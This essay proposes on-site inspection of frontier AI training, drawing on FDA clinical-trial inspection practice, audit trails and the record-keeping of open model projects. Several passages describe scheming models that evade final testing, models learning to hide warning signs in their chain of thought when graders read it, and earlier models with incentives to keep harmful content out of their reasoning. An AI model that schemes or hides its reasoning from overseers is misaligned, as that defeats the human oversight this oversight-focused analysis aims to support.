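# On-site inspection of frontier AI training: what it would require

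## What does it mean to reconstruct how a model was trained?

In an on-site inspection of frontier AI training, people from outside a company examine its original records, question its staff and work out for themselves how it built a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them and keep most of the details private, partly for good commercial and security reasons. Drug regulators have long faced a similar problem. Their inspectors can visit a hospital that took part in a drug trial and check the manufacturer's reported results against the hospital's own patient files. Whether inspectors could do something comparable at an AI company depends on what happens during training and what traces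 it leaves.

### The stages of a training pipeline

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training pipeline is the series of steps that sets them, from collecting data to releasing a product. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) represents the core of this pipeline as a sequence of phases (D₀, J₀), (D₁, J₁) and so on, where Dᵢ is the data for phase i and Jᵢ is its objective, the quantity that training in that phase is meant to improve. Phase i starts from parameters θᵢ, which the earlier phases produced. The finished model therefore depends on every dataset, every objective and their order, but nobody has a reliable way to recover that sequence from the parameters.

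Commercial developers publish little about the phases of their training. The best public view comes from fully open models, whose makers release the data, code and logs along with the model. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, November 2026) documents six such models, with 380 checkpoints (copies of a model's parameters saved during training) and the logs of 58 training runs. The largest has 375 billion parameters and competes with strong open models of its size. A company like OpenAI presumably runs a bigger and less tidy version of the same process.

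The first stage, data collection and filtering, turns raw text into a corpus of clean text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and shuffled into the order training will use. The K2 Team drew its web data from 19 sources, including Wikipedia, legal texts and three large web crawls. It removed duplicates and personal information and filtered by language, web address and quality. It also used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it written by two other language models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The team chose not to check most of this text, reasoning that a wrong final answer spoils a few tokens among thousands of useful ones. For each document, a developer could record where and when it obtained the text and which version of which filter kept or dropped it. For synthetic text, it could also record the model and prompt that produced it.

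Pretraining starts with that corpus, the training code and a set of initial parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training code adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. The K2 Team's largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens this way. Pretraining produces checkpoints, and the developer can log the settings, the hardware, the order of the data and the loss at every step.

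Training seldom runs uninterrupted from start to finish. During the K2 run the loss would jump, often with little warning, and the team would return to a checkpoint and try again. In 40 cases it went back further than the latest checkpoint, once by 4,217 steps. In the first of the run's two phases, 69% of the jumps happened on stretches that the team later discarded, so anyone who had only the history of the final model would miss most of them. Some developers then add a shorter mid-training phase on more carefully chosen data. The K2 Team used 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase and increased, in steps, the length of text that the model can handle at once.

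Fine-tuning trains a checkpoint on demonstrations, which are example requests with answers worth copying, to produce a model that behaves more like an assistant. The most important record for reconstructing this step is which person or model wrote each demonstration, and under what instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks inside an environment such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A grader, which may be a short program or another model, scores each attempt, and the training code adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The stage takes in a checkpoint, the tasks and the graders, and produces a new checkpoint and a very large number of attempts. Those attempts are the training data for this stage, so the data do not exist until it runs. A developer that doesn't save the attempts cannot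 collect them afterwards, though it could still log each task, the grader's code and every score.

An outsider cannot assume that these stages follow a standard order, or even happen one after another. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, merged their parameters into one model within minutes, and did its fine-tuning last. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open model that was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

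Throughout this process, developers run checkpoints on test questions, and the scores affect what they do next. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found that the model handled unfamiliar software formats badly, so it focused the last round of fine-tuning on that weakness. A useful record would therefore link each score to a specific checkpoint and to the decision that followed.

At release, the developer turns the chosen checkpoint into a product, often in several compressed versions. It could record exactly which file it shipped, who approved it and which tests that file had passed. The link between a file and its test results is easy to lose. For example, the K2 Team notes that two of the benchmark scores for its 3.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter models come from later checkpoints, which it had altered to stop the models falling into repetitive loops.

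### Reconstruction and lineage

Reconstructing how a model was trained means working out from records who did what, when and with what result, without relying on the word of the people who did it. The records must show which datasets and objectives the developer used, in what order, what it decided between stages, and which attempts it abandoned. Data lineage is the recorded path of a piece of data from its origin through every change to its final use. For example, a developer might collect a web page in a crawl, keep it after four rounds of filtering, have another model turn it into a synthetic dialogue, and train only on the dialogue. The page's lineage would show each of those steps.

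Reconstructing how a model was trained is different from reproducing the model. Someone with the K2 Team's data and code could train a similar model and show that the recipe works, but that wouldn't show whether the team followed the recipe on the original run. Even for this unusually open release, the training timeline is slightly incomplete. It omits the time between stages, when the team prepared data and ran side experiments, and gives no duration for one reinforcement-learning stage of the smallest model, which arrived as a checkpoint without a logged time.

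Testing a finished model may not show what it was trained on, so inspectors also need the training records. Suppose a company announces that it left certain virology papers out of its training data to make the model less useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. A tester asks the model questions that those papers answer. Poor answers could mean that the company kept its promise, or that it trained on the papers and then used fine-tuning to suppress the answers. Good answers wouldn't prove that it broke its promise, because other websites quote the papers and a second copy may have come in through a different crawl. The K2 Team's duplicate removal, for example, keeps the copy from the higher-ranking source, so a developer using this method that dropped that source beforehand would leave the lower-ranking copy in place. Synthetic text in the training data could also contain the information,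 because the model that wrote it may have trained on the papers.

The model could give good or poor answers under either history. To establish which one is true, an inspector would need the list of files that went into every run, the filter's log and some assurance that the list is complete, since a single unlogged run could invalidate the conclusion. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the origin of training data among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It considers the techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for that kind of proof.

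Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for warning signs. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide those signs, so developers try not to show the reasoning to the reward function, which grades the model during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Questioning the finished models could not have revealed the 8% figure, because only the developer's records contain it.

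### How inspection differs from other outside checks

An inspection is an examination by someone with the authority, or an agreed right, to see original records, question staff and choose what to check. The right to choose what to check matters a great deal, because a developer that picks the sample also influences the result.

Model evaluation gives a model tasks and scores its performance. It is the right way to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack today, a question for which the model's history hardly matters. An audit of policies compares a company's written rules with some standard and may check whether staff follow them. A company with excellent rules could pass even if nobody could trace how it trained its model. A transparency report contains what the developer chose to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot earn trust, because many of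 the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which third parties verify a developer's claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. These audits cover far more than training, including information security and how a company makes safety decisions, and reconstruction would be one part of them.

Medicine uses the word "audit" more narrowly than people do in AI. In the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current text of the international standard for drug trials, an audit is an examination by the company running the trial, its contractor or the institution taking part, while an inspection is an official review by a regulatory authority. Most of what people now call AI auditing falls between the two, because outsiders do the work on terms the developer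 has agreed to.

The nearest existing proposal for AI is *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. It describes three kinds of outside check on training, mainly on the stages after pretraining. In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test copies of the model saved during training. In data inspections, they examine fine-tuning data, reinforcement-learning environments and the model's attempts at tasks. In process reviews, the developer documents what it noticed during training and how it responded. Process reviews address a problem that a complete archive of data could still miss. If a developer responds to alarming reasoning by adding training data with nicer-looking reasoning, and does this often enough, it comes close to training the model to hide the problem, even though each step was reasonable. But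 a process review depends on the developer's own account, so an inspector would want to check it against logs and messages from the time.

Apollo Research argues for checking the training run because of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want. It argues that a scheming model can pass final testing only if it chooses well when to scheme and its reasoning is too opaque for outsiders to predict what it would do elsewhere. Checking the training run helps if such a model was easier to catch earlier, which Apollo Research thinks is likely, though it is very uncertain. The case for reconstruction does not depend on this premise, because it is worth establishing whether a company excluded a dataset or let a grader read a model's reasoning even if no model ever schemes.

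### The clinical trial as a comparison

A clinical trial tests a medical product on people. The sponsor, usually the company that hopes to sell the product, is responsible for starting, managing and financing the trial. A document called the protocol sets out the trial's aims, design, methods and statistics. An investigator, normally a doctor, is responsible for running the trial at a site, such as a hospital. Staff there write what they observe in each patient's file. This file is a source record, meaning the first record of an event, and an inspector can check every later copy against it. The investigator reports the data that the protocol requires to the sponsor on a set of case report forms for each patient. The sponsor pools and analyses the data from these forms, then sends the results to a regulator.

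The regulator has to judge the product from data it did not collect, and the company that gathered the data profits from a good result, so regulators send inspectors to trial sites. *PART II* of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) instructions for such inspections lists verifying the accuracy and reliability of the data the agency receives as one of three objectives, alongside protecting the people in trials and checking compliance with its rules. A government or an auditor judging a frontier model is in much the same position. In a trial, however, the hospital keeps patient files for its own reasons and sends the sponsor only the forms, so an inspector can compare records held by two organisations. An AI developer is sponsor, investigator and site, and it may hold every copy of the records.

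The question became pressing in late 2026. In early December six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Three US states have laid the groundwork for outside audits, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from four outside groups would assess its models from inside the company. NPR described the terms as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

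## How do clinical inspectors rebuild a trial from its records?

FDA inspectors usually reach a trial site after the trial has ended, sometimes long after. They cannot watch the doctors at work, so they compare records that different people made at different times and look for discrepancies.

The FDA publishes its inspectors' manuals, called compliance programmes, so hospitals can read them too. Programme 7348.811 (FDA, 2008) explains how to inspect an investigator. Programme 7348.810, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (FDA, 2021), covers the companies behind trials and the contractors they hire. The Front Room, a catalogue of clinical trial rules, lists later editions of both, from 2025 and 2023. *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (FDA, 2025) is the current guide to how inspectors announce themselves, ask for records and report back. It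 replaced an information sheet for trial sites (FDA, 2010).

### From assignment to opening interview

Most of these inspections begin when a company applies for approval of a drug and staff at FDA headquarters pick some of the sites that tested it. They pick an average of two or three sites per protocol, according to Alfaro's *FDA’s Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (2024). In fiscal year 2023 the agency made about 420 such inspections, 82% of them at investigators' sites and the rest at contractors and sponsors. Staff choose from a full list because the sponsor must submit a table of every site that screened or enrolled patients, as RAPS's *FDA finalizes BIMO electronic submission guidance* reports.

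Headquarters then sends the inspector an assignment. It contains the protocol, any specific concerns about the site, and sometimes a sampling plan, which the FDA defines as instructions on how many records to review and how to select them. It may also contain tables of the data that the sponsor submitted for that site. These tables give the inspector a copy of the reported results that the site cannot change before the visit. If the trial is still running, there may be no submitted data, and the inspector can then only compare the patient files with the case report forms.

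The FDA normally calls ahead so that the right people and records will be there. It can skip the call if a warning might affect what inspectors find. It wants the gap between the call and the visit to be as short as possible, and inspectors must report any attempt to delay them by more than ten working days without good reason.

On arrival, the inspector shows credentials and gives the person in charge a notice of inspection, Form 482. Outside the United States, inspectors show credentials but do not issue the form. If the site refuses entry, the inspector explains the law, leaves the notice and departs, and the agency can seek a warrant. Otherwise, the inspector holds an opening interview and explains the reason for the visit if the call did not make it clear. Staff describe their electronic systems and how to access them. The FDA expects sites to have that access ready when inspectors arrive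 and to provide copies of electronic records on request.

### Who did what, and when

The inspector next works out how the site divided up the work. Under programme 7348.811, the inspector gets a list of the tasks that the investigator delegated and, if there is any doubt, checks that the people who did them were qualified. The FDA's 2010 sheet gave examples of what inspectors ask staff, including who checked that each patient was eligible, who obtained consent, and who collected reports of side effects. Inspectors then compare the answers with the records.

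The inspector also collects several dates, including when the ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) approved the protocol, when the site screened its first patient, when the first patient signed a consent form, when the first patient received the drug, and when the last follow-up took place. These dates have to fall in a certain order. If the first dose came before the committee's approval, the inspector can see that something went wrong without knowing anything about the disease.

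An FDA inspector's job is to establish whether staff followed the protocol and whether the data are real. The agency tells inspectors not to evaluate the science of the study, and reviewers at headquarters judge whether the drug works. This division of labour makes it possible to train inspectors who can check trials in many areas of medicine.

### Reading the patient files

The inspector starts with the consent forms, reading all of them if the site enrolled 25 patients or fewer and a representative number at larger sites. Before any study procedure, each patient, or someone entitled to act for them, should have signed the version of the form that was current at the time. If some forms have problems, the inspector reads more to find out how widespread the problems are, and reports how many forms they reviewed and how many had problems.

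Inspectors then examine the source records, such as hospital charts, laboratory reports and nurses' notes. Their instructions include checking that the records are good enough to show that every patient was "alive and available" for as long as the site says they took part. This is a basic check on a dataset. An investigator who invents a patient must also invent a whole medical history.

Inspectors can also check records made outside the trial. According to the FDA's 2010 sheet, they may read a patient's medical notes from before the study to confirm that a doctor had diagnosed the condition and that the patient was not taking a prohibited medicine. A doctor writing before the trial began had no reason to make the notes fit its data. The sheet also says inspectors may read later notes to see whether the site followed the patient up and reported all side effects.

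### Comparing the files with the submitted data

The inspector compares the source records with the case report forms, and both with the sponsor's tables. Alfaro lists the main targets as the measurements used to judge whether the drug works, the side effects, and departures from the protocol. The inspector also finds out who filled in the case report forms and where the information came from. If someone corrected a form, the inspector finds out who did it, why, and whether the investigator knew.

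Inspectors have to compare the submitted data with the patient's file in both directions. They look for each submitted value in the file to see whether the reported results have support. To find what the site left out, they must start from the file and check whether each side effect mentioned there reached the sponsor.

Drug accountability gives the inspector a count that does not depend on the patient files. The site should be able to account for every bottle the sponsor shipped. If it received 400 bottles, dispensed 310 and returned 80, ten are missing. The bottle numbers also matter, since the bottles in a blinded trial look alike and the number may be the best evidence of what a patient took. In an FDA training exercise (2018), inspectors obtained a site's log of bottle numbers and its electronic case report form. They confirmed which bottles the site had dispensed but could not confirm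 the data discrepancies that had prompted the visit.

### Closing meeting, Form 483 and classification

Inspectors are supposed to raise problems as they find them, ideally every day, so that staff can explain them or produce a missing document. At the end they hold a closing meeting with the person in charge. If they have seen significant departures from the regulations, they leave a written list of them, called Form 483. They raise smaller problems in conversation and record them in their report. The form should not list departures from FDA guidance that break no regulation. The FDA issued a Form 483 after 156 of its 692 inspections of investigators in the 2024 fiscal year.

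The site does not have to reply, but if it does so within 15 business days, the FDA will generally consider the reply before deciding what to do next. The FDA advises sites to address each observation separately, give reasons if they disagree, and attach supporting documents.

The inspector writes a full report with copies of the evidence and proposes a classification, but staff at headquarters make the final decision. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing objectionable. "Voluntary action indicated" means the inspector found problems, but not serious enough for the agency to act. "Official action indicated" means the problems were serious and the agency recommends action. The FDA publishes the result. According to an archived part of programme 7348.811, the FDA's options in bad cases include rejecting all the data from that site, starting proceedings to disqualify the investigator,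 and referring the case to other authorities.

In Europe, inspectors work for national authorities, and the EMA coordinates their visits for drugs that companies want to sell across the EU. They grade each finding as critical, major or minor in a written report, to which the site or sponsor responds, whereas the FDA classifies the whole inspection. EU law also requires the sponsor and the investigator to keep a trial master file, a set of documents from which an inspector can verify how the trial went, for 25 years after the trial ends. For drug trials in the US, investigators must keep their records for two years after the drug is approved, or two years after the study stops if the drug fails.

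### Tracing one blood pressure reading

Suppose a company tests a drug for high blood pressure. The dataset it submits lists patient 031's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) as 138 at the week-12 visit. An inspector wants to know whether the nurse saw that number.

**From the submitted dataset to the study database.** The database has three readings from that visit, 146, 139 and 137, but not the submitted 138. The protocol requires staff to take three readings and the sponsor to average the last two, which gives 138. Averaging all three would have given about 141. If the inspector could not reproduce the submitted number by following this rule, the most likely cause would be an error in the program that built the analysis dataset. That would be more serious than one nurse's mistake, because the same program processed every patient at every site. Inspectors mostly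 make these checks at the sponsor, and programme 7348.810 covers them.

Once the data are complete, the sponsor locks the database, normally before anyone analysing the results learns which patients received the drug. The inspector compares the date of the lock with the date of the last change to patient 031's readings. If the sponsor later unlocked the database, the inspector finds out who approved it, why, and what changed. The reason may be innocent, such as a late laboratory correction, but someone who changed a reading after learning that patient 031 was on the drug could have been trying to influence the result.

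**From the current value to the audit trail.** The *Electronic Information Systems Policy* of the NIAID, a US government institute that funds trials, defines an audit trail as "documentation that allows reconstruction of the course of events", a definition taken from an international guideline. For patient 031, the trail shows that a nurse entered the second reading as 149 at 10:12 on 14 March, and that a coordinator changed it to 139 on 2 April with the reason "typing error". The change lowered the reported value from 143 to 138. Under programme 7348.810, the inspector establishes who requested the change, who authorised it, who made it, when and why. If an employee of the sponsor changed the number without the investigator's approval, the site no longer controls its own data. The inspector also checks whether anyone could turn the audit trail off, and whether anyone ever did.

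Sometimes the audit trail is missing. Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025) describes a November 2024 letter about a trial in which somebody had deleted critical outcome data along with their audit trails. The FDA cited two violations, one of which was failing to let its staff see, copy and verify records. So a company cannot escape an inspection by having no records to show.

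The audit trail shows that the coordinator changed 149 to 139, but not whether the change was correct. To check that, the inspector needs the bedside note the nurse made at the time. If the nurse wrote 139, the first entry was a typing error and the correction was proper. If the nurse wrote 149, the coordinator replaced a correct value with a false one, and the inspector will want to see that coordinator's other corrections. If there is no note, the nurse may have typed the reading straight into the database, which is acceptable if the sponsor authorised it in advance and defined the database entry as the source record. Otherwise the submitted value has no support.

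The source may also be electronic. According to DiMe, an organisation that promotes digital measurement in medicine, the FDA does not intend to assess whether a hospital's own record system meets its rules on electronic records, but the rules apply once the data move into the sponsor's system. If a wearable cuff sent the reading automatically, inspectors look at DiMe's "durable electronic data repository", the permanent store for the device's data, not the device. A mismatch between the store and the study database would point to a fault in the transfer.

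An inspector can't repeat a blood pressure reading, so they compare the nurse's note with other records from the same day. The nurse's name should be on the list of people with delegated tasks. The visit should match the records of blood samples, appointments and bottles handed out. If another hospital had admitted patient 031 that morning, the reading was probably invented. Someone who falsified all these records consistently might still deceive an inspector, but they would need help or passwords from several departments.

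### The standards behind the records

This kind of tracing only works if staff make records that meet certain criteria. The HCCA, an association of health-care compliance staff, teaches five under the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Regulators and companies later added complete, consistent, enduring and available to form ALCOA+. The EMA's guideline on computerised systems and electronic data, in force since 2023, also includes traceable.

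| Criterion | What it means for the blood pressure reading |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows which nurse took the reading, under a login that nobody else uses. |
| Legible | Other people can read and understand the note years later. |
| Contemporaneous | The nurse recorded the reading during the visit. |
| Original | The site still has the first note, or a certified copy of it. |
| Accurate | The note matches the cuff, and a correction leaves the old number visible. |
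| Complete | The file includes the 146, even though the average ignores it. |
| Consistent | The dates and times fit the consent form, the doses and the other visits. |
| Enduring | The record survives new software and staff turnover for as long as the law requires. |
| Available | Staff can produce it when an inspector asks. |
| Traceable | An inspector can follow the number, and every change to it, from the cuff to the dataset. |

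Alfaro describes an inspection that centered on two of these criteria. In a late-stage trial, a doctor rated each patient on ten scales, from 0 to 6, and was supposed to enter the ratings in an electronic device before a three-hour infusion of the drug. One patient's infusion ran from 9:30 to 12:30 and another's from 9:40 to 12:40, but the time stamps showed that the doctor began entering their ratings at 12:45 and 12:52. The doctor said that the assessments had taken place before the infusions and that the entries came from memory, which would mean recalling twenty scores some three hours later. The device had not broken down and there were no paper notes. For some patients, the doctor had also used a colleague's login.

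The FDA could not establish when the assessments took place, so it neither accepted nor rejected the doctor's account. It classified the inspection as "voluntary action indicated" and recommended a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the statistics under different assumptions about the doubtful data to see whether the conclusion holds. This seems a sensible response to suspicious but inconclusive records, and someone judging a model could do the same.

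The US rule on electronic records, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1997. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record, without hiding what was there before. Each electronic signature must belong to one person. According to programme 7348.810, the FDA intends to use discretion in enforcing the provisions on audit trails, system validation, and copying and keeping records, and inspectors must consult their supervisors before citing a breach of Part 11 on a Form 483. Companies must still meet the older regulations that require adequate records.

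The FDA updated its advice in *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024). A summary by the law firm Cooley, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* (2024), highlights the idea of a data originator, which is a person, computer system or device with permission to enter, change or send data. Every piece of data should have an originator, and the sponsor should keep a list of originators for inspectors. This idea would transfer easily to AI training, where programs and other models produce much of the data.

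The European guideline is more detailed about how systems should work. Audit trails should be on from the start and protected against the people whose actions they record, including system administrators as far as possible. The guideline also covers who holds the data, which Part 11 mostly does not. A sponsor should not have exclusive control of what the sites enter, because it could then change the data without anyone being able to tell. Investigators keep their own access and, after the trial, their own copy.

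These rules have often produced an enormous amount of paperwork in trials. The latest revision of the international standard, E6(R3), which regulators and drug companies finalised in January 2025, is meant to limit this. Sponsors should identify what is critical to patients' safety and the reliability of the results, and concentrate their checks there. In the blood pressure trial, the week-12 reading is used to judge whether the drug worked, so it deserves close protection, while an error in a patient's recorded height probably changes nothing. Source records must still be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete.

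The FDA's inspectors already work similarly. Programme 7348.810 directs them to critical data, such as the main measure of benefit and the safety data, and critical procedures, such as assigning patients to groups at random. The weakness of proportionality is that the sponsor first decides what counts as critical. Inspectors therefore have to examine that decision as well as the records, because otherwise a sponsor could keep poor records of anything it didn't want checked.

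### Why the plan has to come first

Even with a perfect log of what happened, an inspector needs to know what was supposed to happen. In Alfaro's case, entering a rating at 12:45 was a problem only because the protocol required it before the infusion. In the blood pressure example, the inspector could not have checked the 138 without the rule about averaging the last two readings. If the protocol admits only patients with a systolic pressure of at least 140, a flawless record of a patient enrolled at 136 is evidence of a mistake.

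For this reason the inspector first compares the site's copy of the protocol with the one that came with the assignment, to make sure everyone is using the same plan. The plan can change during the trial. The FDA distinguishes an amendment, which is a planned change to the protocol, from a deviation, which is usually an unplanned departure from it. The ethics committee must approve an amendment before the site acts on it, unless patients are in immediate danger. Staff should document and report deviations. Each change has a date and a reason that an inspector can check.

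The statistical analysis plan does the same job for the results by setting out in advance which outcome will decide whether the drug works and how the sponsor will calculate it. Suppose a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company could choose its main outcome afterwards, it could report a false success from entirely accurate records. Inspectors would miss this if they checked only the patient files, but they would find it by comparing the report with the earlier plan.

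Inspectors look for signs that the sponsor saw the results too early. They can check that staff who rehearsed the analysis before the database lock used masked or invented data, and that only authorized people could open folders showing who received which treatment. They also check when the first patient enrolled and when the sponsor registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that keeps a dated description of the trial outside the company's own files.

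AI developers do not usually work to a plan of this kind. The K2 Team, for example, changed the focus of its last round of fine-tuning after seeing how its merged model performed. That is good engineering, and banning it would be a mistake. In a trial, such a change would be made through a dated amendment that gave the reason and was written before anyone acted on it. But developers do make promises about training, such as leaving out certain virology papers or keeping a model's reasoning away from its grader. An inspector could use such a promise as a protocol if the developer wrote it down before the run in enough detail to check. For the virology papers, that would mean a list of them and the rule for finding copies, which the inspector could compare with the training logs.

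## What records would a training pipeline have to keep?

An inspector needs records to check a developer's written promise, such as a list of virology papers to leave out of the training data. Clinical trials have standard records, including the patient's file, the case report form and the audit trail. AI training has no standard equivalents, but a few groups that train models in the open have published records of almost every step. Their releases are the best evidence of what a company could keep.

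### What open projects have published

Apertus is a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The largest first-generation model has 70 billion parameters (*Apertus*, 2025). The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs, and released the code, intermediate checkpoints and scripts for rebuilding the training data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same models were trained further on images and audio as well as text. The team published a list of the training datasets, with versions and licences, and a checkpoint from each main stage after pretraining. An outsider can therefore test the largest model before and after reinforcement learning and see what changed.

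The Allen Institute for AI does much the same with its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed both Apertus 70B and Marin 32B, another open model. Outsiders already use these checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, loaded the newer Olmo 3.1 at four points between the end of pretraining and the final version. It gave the hash of each copy so that readers could check they had the same files.

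*SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, comes with 386 saved training states, one for every 40 billion tokens and in places one for every 20 billion. Anyone can load one and continue training from it. The team also released the order in which the training data was used, so an outsider can work out what text a model was trained on at any step. It published the settings of every run in the paper, including fine-tuning runs whose models it did not release.

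Marin, an open project linked to Stanford, keeps particularly good records of failed experiments. It says it documents them along with every other step from raw data to final model. Each experiment has a public thread on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the training runs are on a public dashboard. Keeping these records does not seem to take a large staff. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a team that had shrunk to one full-time research engineer, guided by a few doctoral students.

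Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin also recorded a forecast before training a model with 129 billion parameters. The team predicted a loss of 2.252, and the run achieved a lower one. It used about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

These projects show that a developer can record nearly everything about a run of moderate size. A company that runs thousands of jobs at once, and regards most of them as trade secrets, would find this harder. Even a published log is the team's own account of what it did.

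Companies that keep their training private say much less about their records. Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals sets a target of 1 January 2027 for centralised records of all its critical AI development activities. The company plans to use AI to search these records for signs of sabotage and other problems. Presumably, it already has many logs scattered across teams and systems.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log for checking whether companies are shifting computing power away from making models more capable. The same log would help an inspector reconstruct training. It would list each research job's owner, GPU type, time window, code and datasets. It would also identify the AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started.

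### Clinical records and their training equivalents

| Clinical record | Training equivalent | What an inspector could learn | Do developers keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's file | Raw data as collected, with source, date and licence | Whether a source was available for training, and on what terms | Xu and colleagues list their datasets with versions and licences. Companies publish little. |
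| Log of patients screened and rejected | Filter code, its settings and a list of what it removed | Whether a promised exclusion took place | Open projects publish the code, which can regenerate the list if the raw data survive. |
| List of which patient received which bottle | Data mixture and order | What the model read, when and how many times | *SwaFlow* includes the order. |
| Record of a patient's visit | Run manifest | What went into one job and who or what started it | *SwaFlow* includes the settings of every run in the paper. |
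| Locked database | Checkpoint and its hash | Whether the model that the developer tested is the one it released | Developers save many checkpoints. How many they keep is mostly unknown. |
| Doctors' ratings of patients | Reinforcement-learning tasks, graders, attempts and scores | What behaviour the training rewarded | Developers have these during training. How long they keep them is mostly unknown. |
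| List of data originators | Synthetic data, with the model and prompt that wrote it | Whether faults could have come from an older model | The K2 Team names the models that wrote much of its synthetic text. |
| Records of patients who dropped out | Abandoned runs and returns to earlier checkpoints | What the developer tried and then left out | Marin and the K2 Team publish many of theirs. |
| Laboratory report | Test results tied to a checkpoint | Whether a score belongs to the released model | Common, though the K2 Team's exceptions show how easily the link breaks. |
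| Protocol amendment | Dated decisions, with reasons | Why the developer changed course | Marin uses public threads. Companies use private messages and documents. |
| Count of bottles received, dispensed and returned | Ledger of GPU-hours | Whether any job is missing from the records | Dean and Larsen propose one. |

Reading the filter's code would not be enough to check the promise about virology papers. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that misconfigured filters had failed for several model generations to remove a set of research transcripts. A count of removed documents would have been close to zero for those transcripts, which an inspector could have spotted quickly.

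Records of licences and permissions also need dates. The Apertus team respects website owners' requests not to collect their pages and applies those requests to older crawls as well, so it might have to remove a page that was acceptable when collected. An inspector checking this would need to know when the team collected each page, when the owner objected and when the team built the final dataset.

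The inspector needs to know what proportion of the training tokens came from each source, as well as which files were in the dataset, because a file's presence does not show how much the model learned from it. Developers draw on each source in a set proportion and may repeat small ones. If a run of 10 trillion tokens takes 0.5% of them from a source that holds 10 billion, the model reads 50 billion tokens from that source. It therefore sees each document about five times and is more likely to memorise it.

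The job's settings also determine which parts of each document the model learns to produce. Anthropic prepared some examples in which an AI misbehaves and then admits it, intending to train only on the admission. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, a bug gave equal weight to all of the AI's turns, so the training also taught the misbehaviour. Anthropic restarted training from a point before the mistake. An inspector who saw only the data files would have thought them harmless.

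For this reason the run manifest should come from the program that runs the job, which can record what it loads as it loads it. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a small study of model reasoning, every test run writes a manifest with the code version, the exact model version, the GPU and the software packages. A training job would add the hashes of its datasets, the starting checkpoint, the weight given to each part of the data, and the person or agent that launched it. Staff who filled in the manifest a week later would be working from memory, like the doctor who entered patients' ratings that way.

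A developer would need to record who checked each reinforcement learning task and grader, and when. Anthropic says in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it scored its environments for incentives to seek power, and that staff then reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. It also reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its riskier environments for several weeks, and that some will stay paused until staff review them. For each environment, an inspector would want to see the reviewer's name, the date of the review and the version reviewed, since the review doesn't cover later changes to the grader.

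Synthetic data can require an inspector to look back through several generations of models. Anthropic's risk report describes how Mythos Preview's early training used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from transcripts of still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An old training decision can therefore influence a new model even if nobody repeats it, so the developer needs to keep a model's records after it stops selling that model.

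Records should include abandoned runs, because a developer can mislead people by choosing which results to report. If it trains 20 versions of a model and publishes the one that passes a safety test, the score may be accurate but partly due to luck, as when a drug company measures 20 outcomes and reports only the best. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), a study in which AI agents run machine-learning experiments, shows what a suitable record might look like. The system records the proposal and the reason for it before each trial starts, and each trial ends as kept, discarded or failed. The study published 60 of the resulting ledgers. One set of trials run without these controls produced no valid trial and has no ledger, so someone reading only the ledgers would not know it took place.

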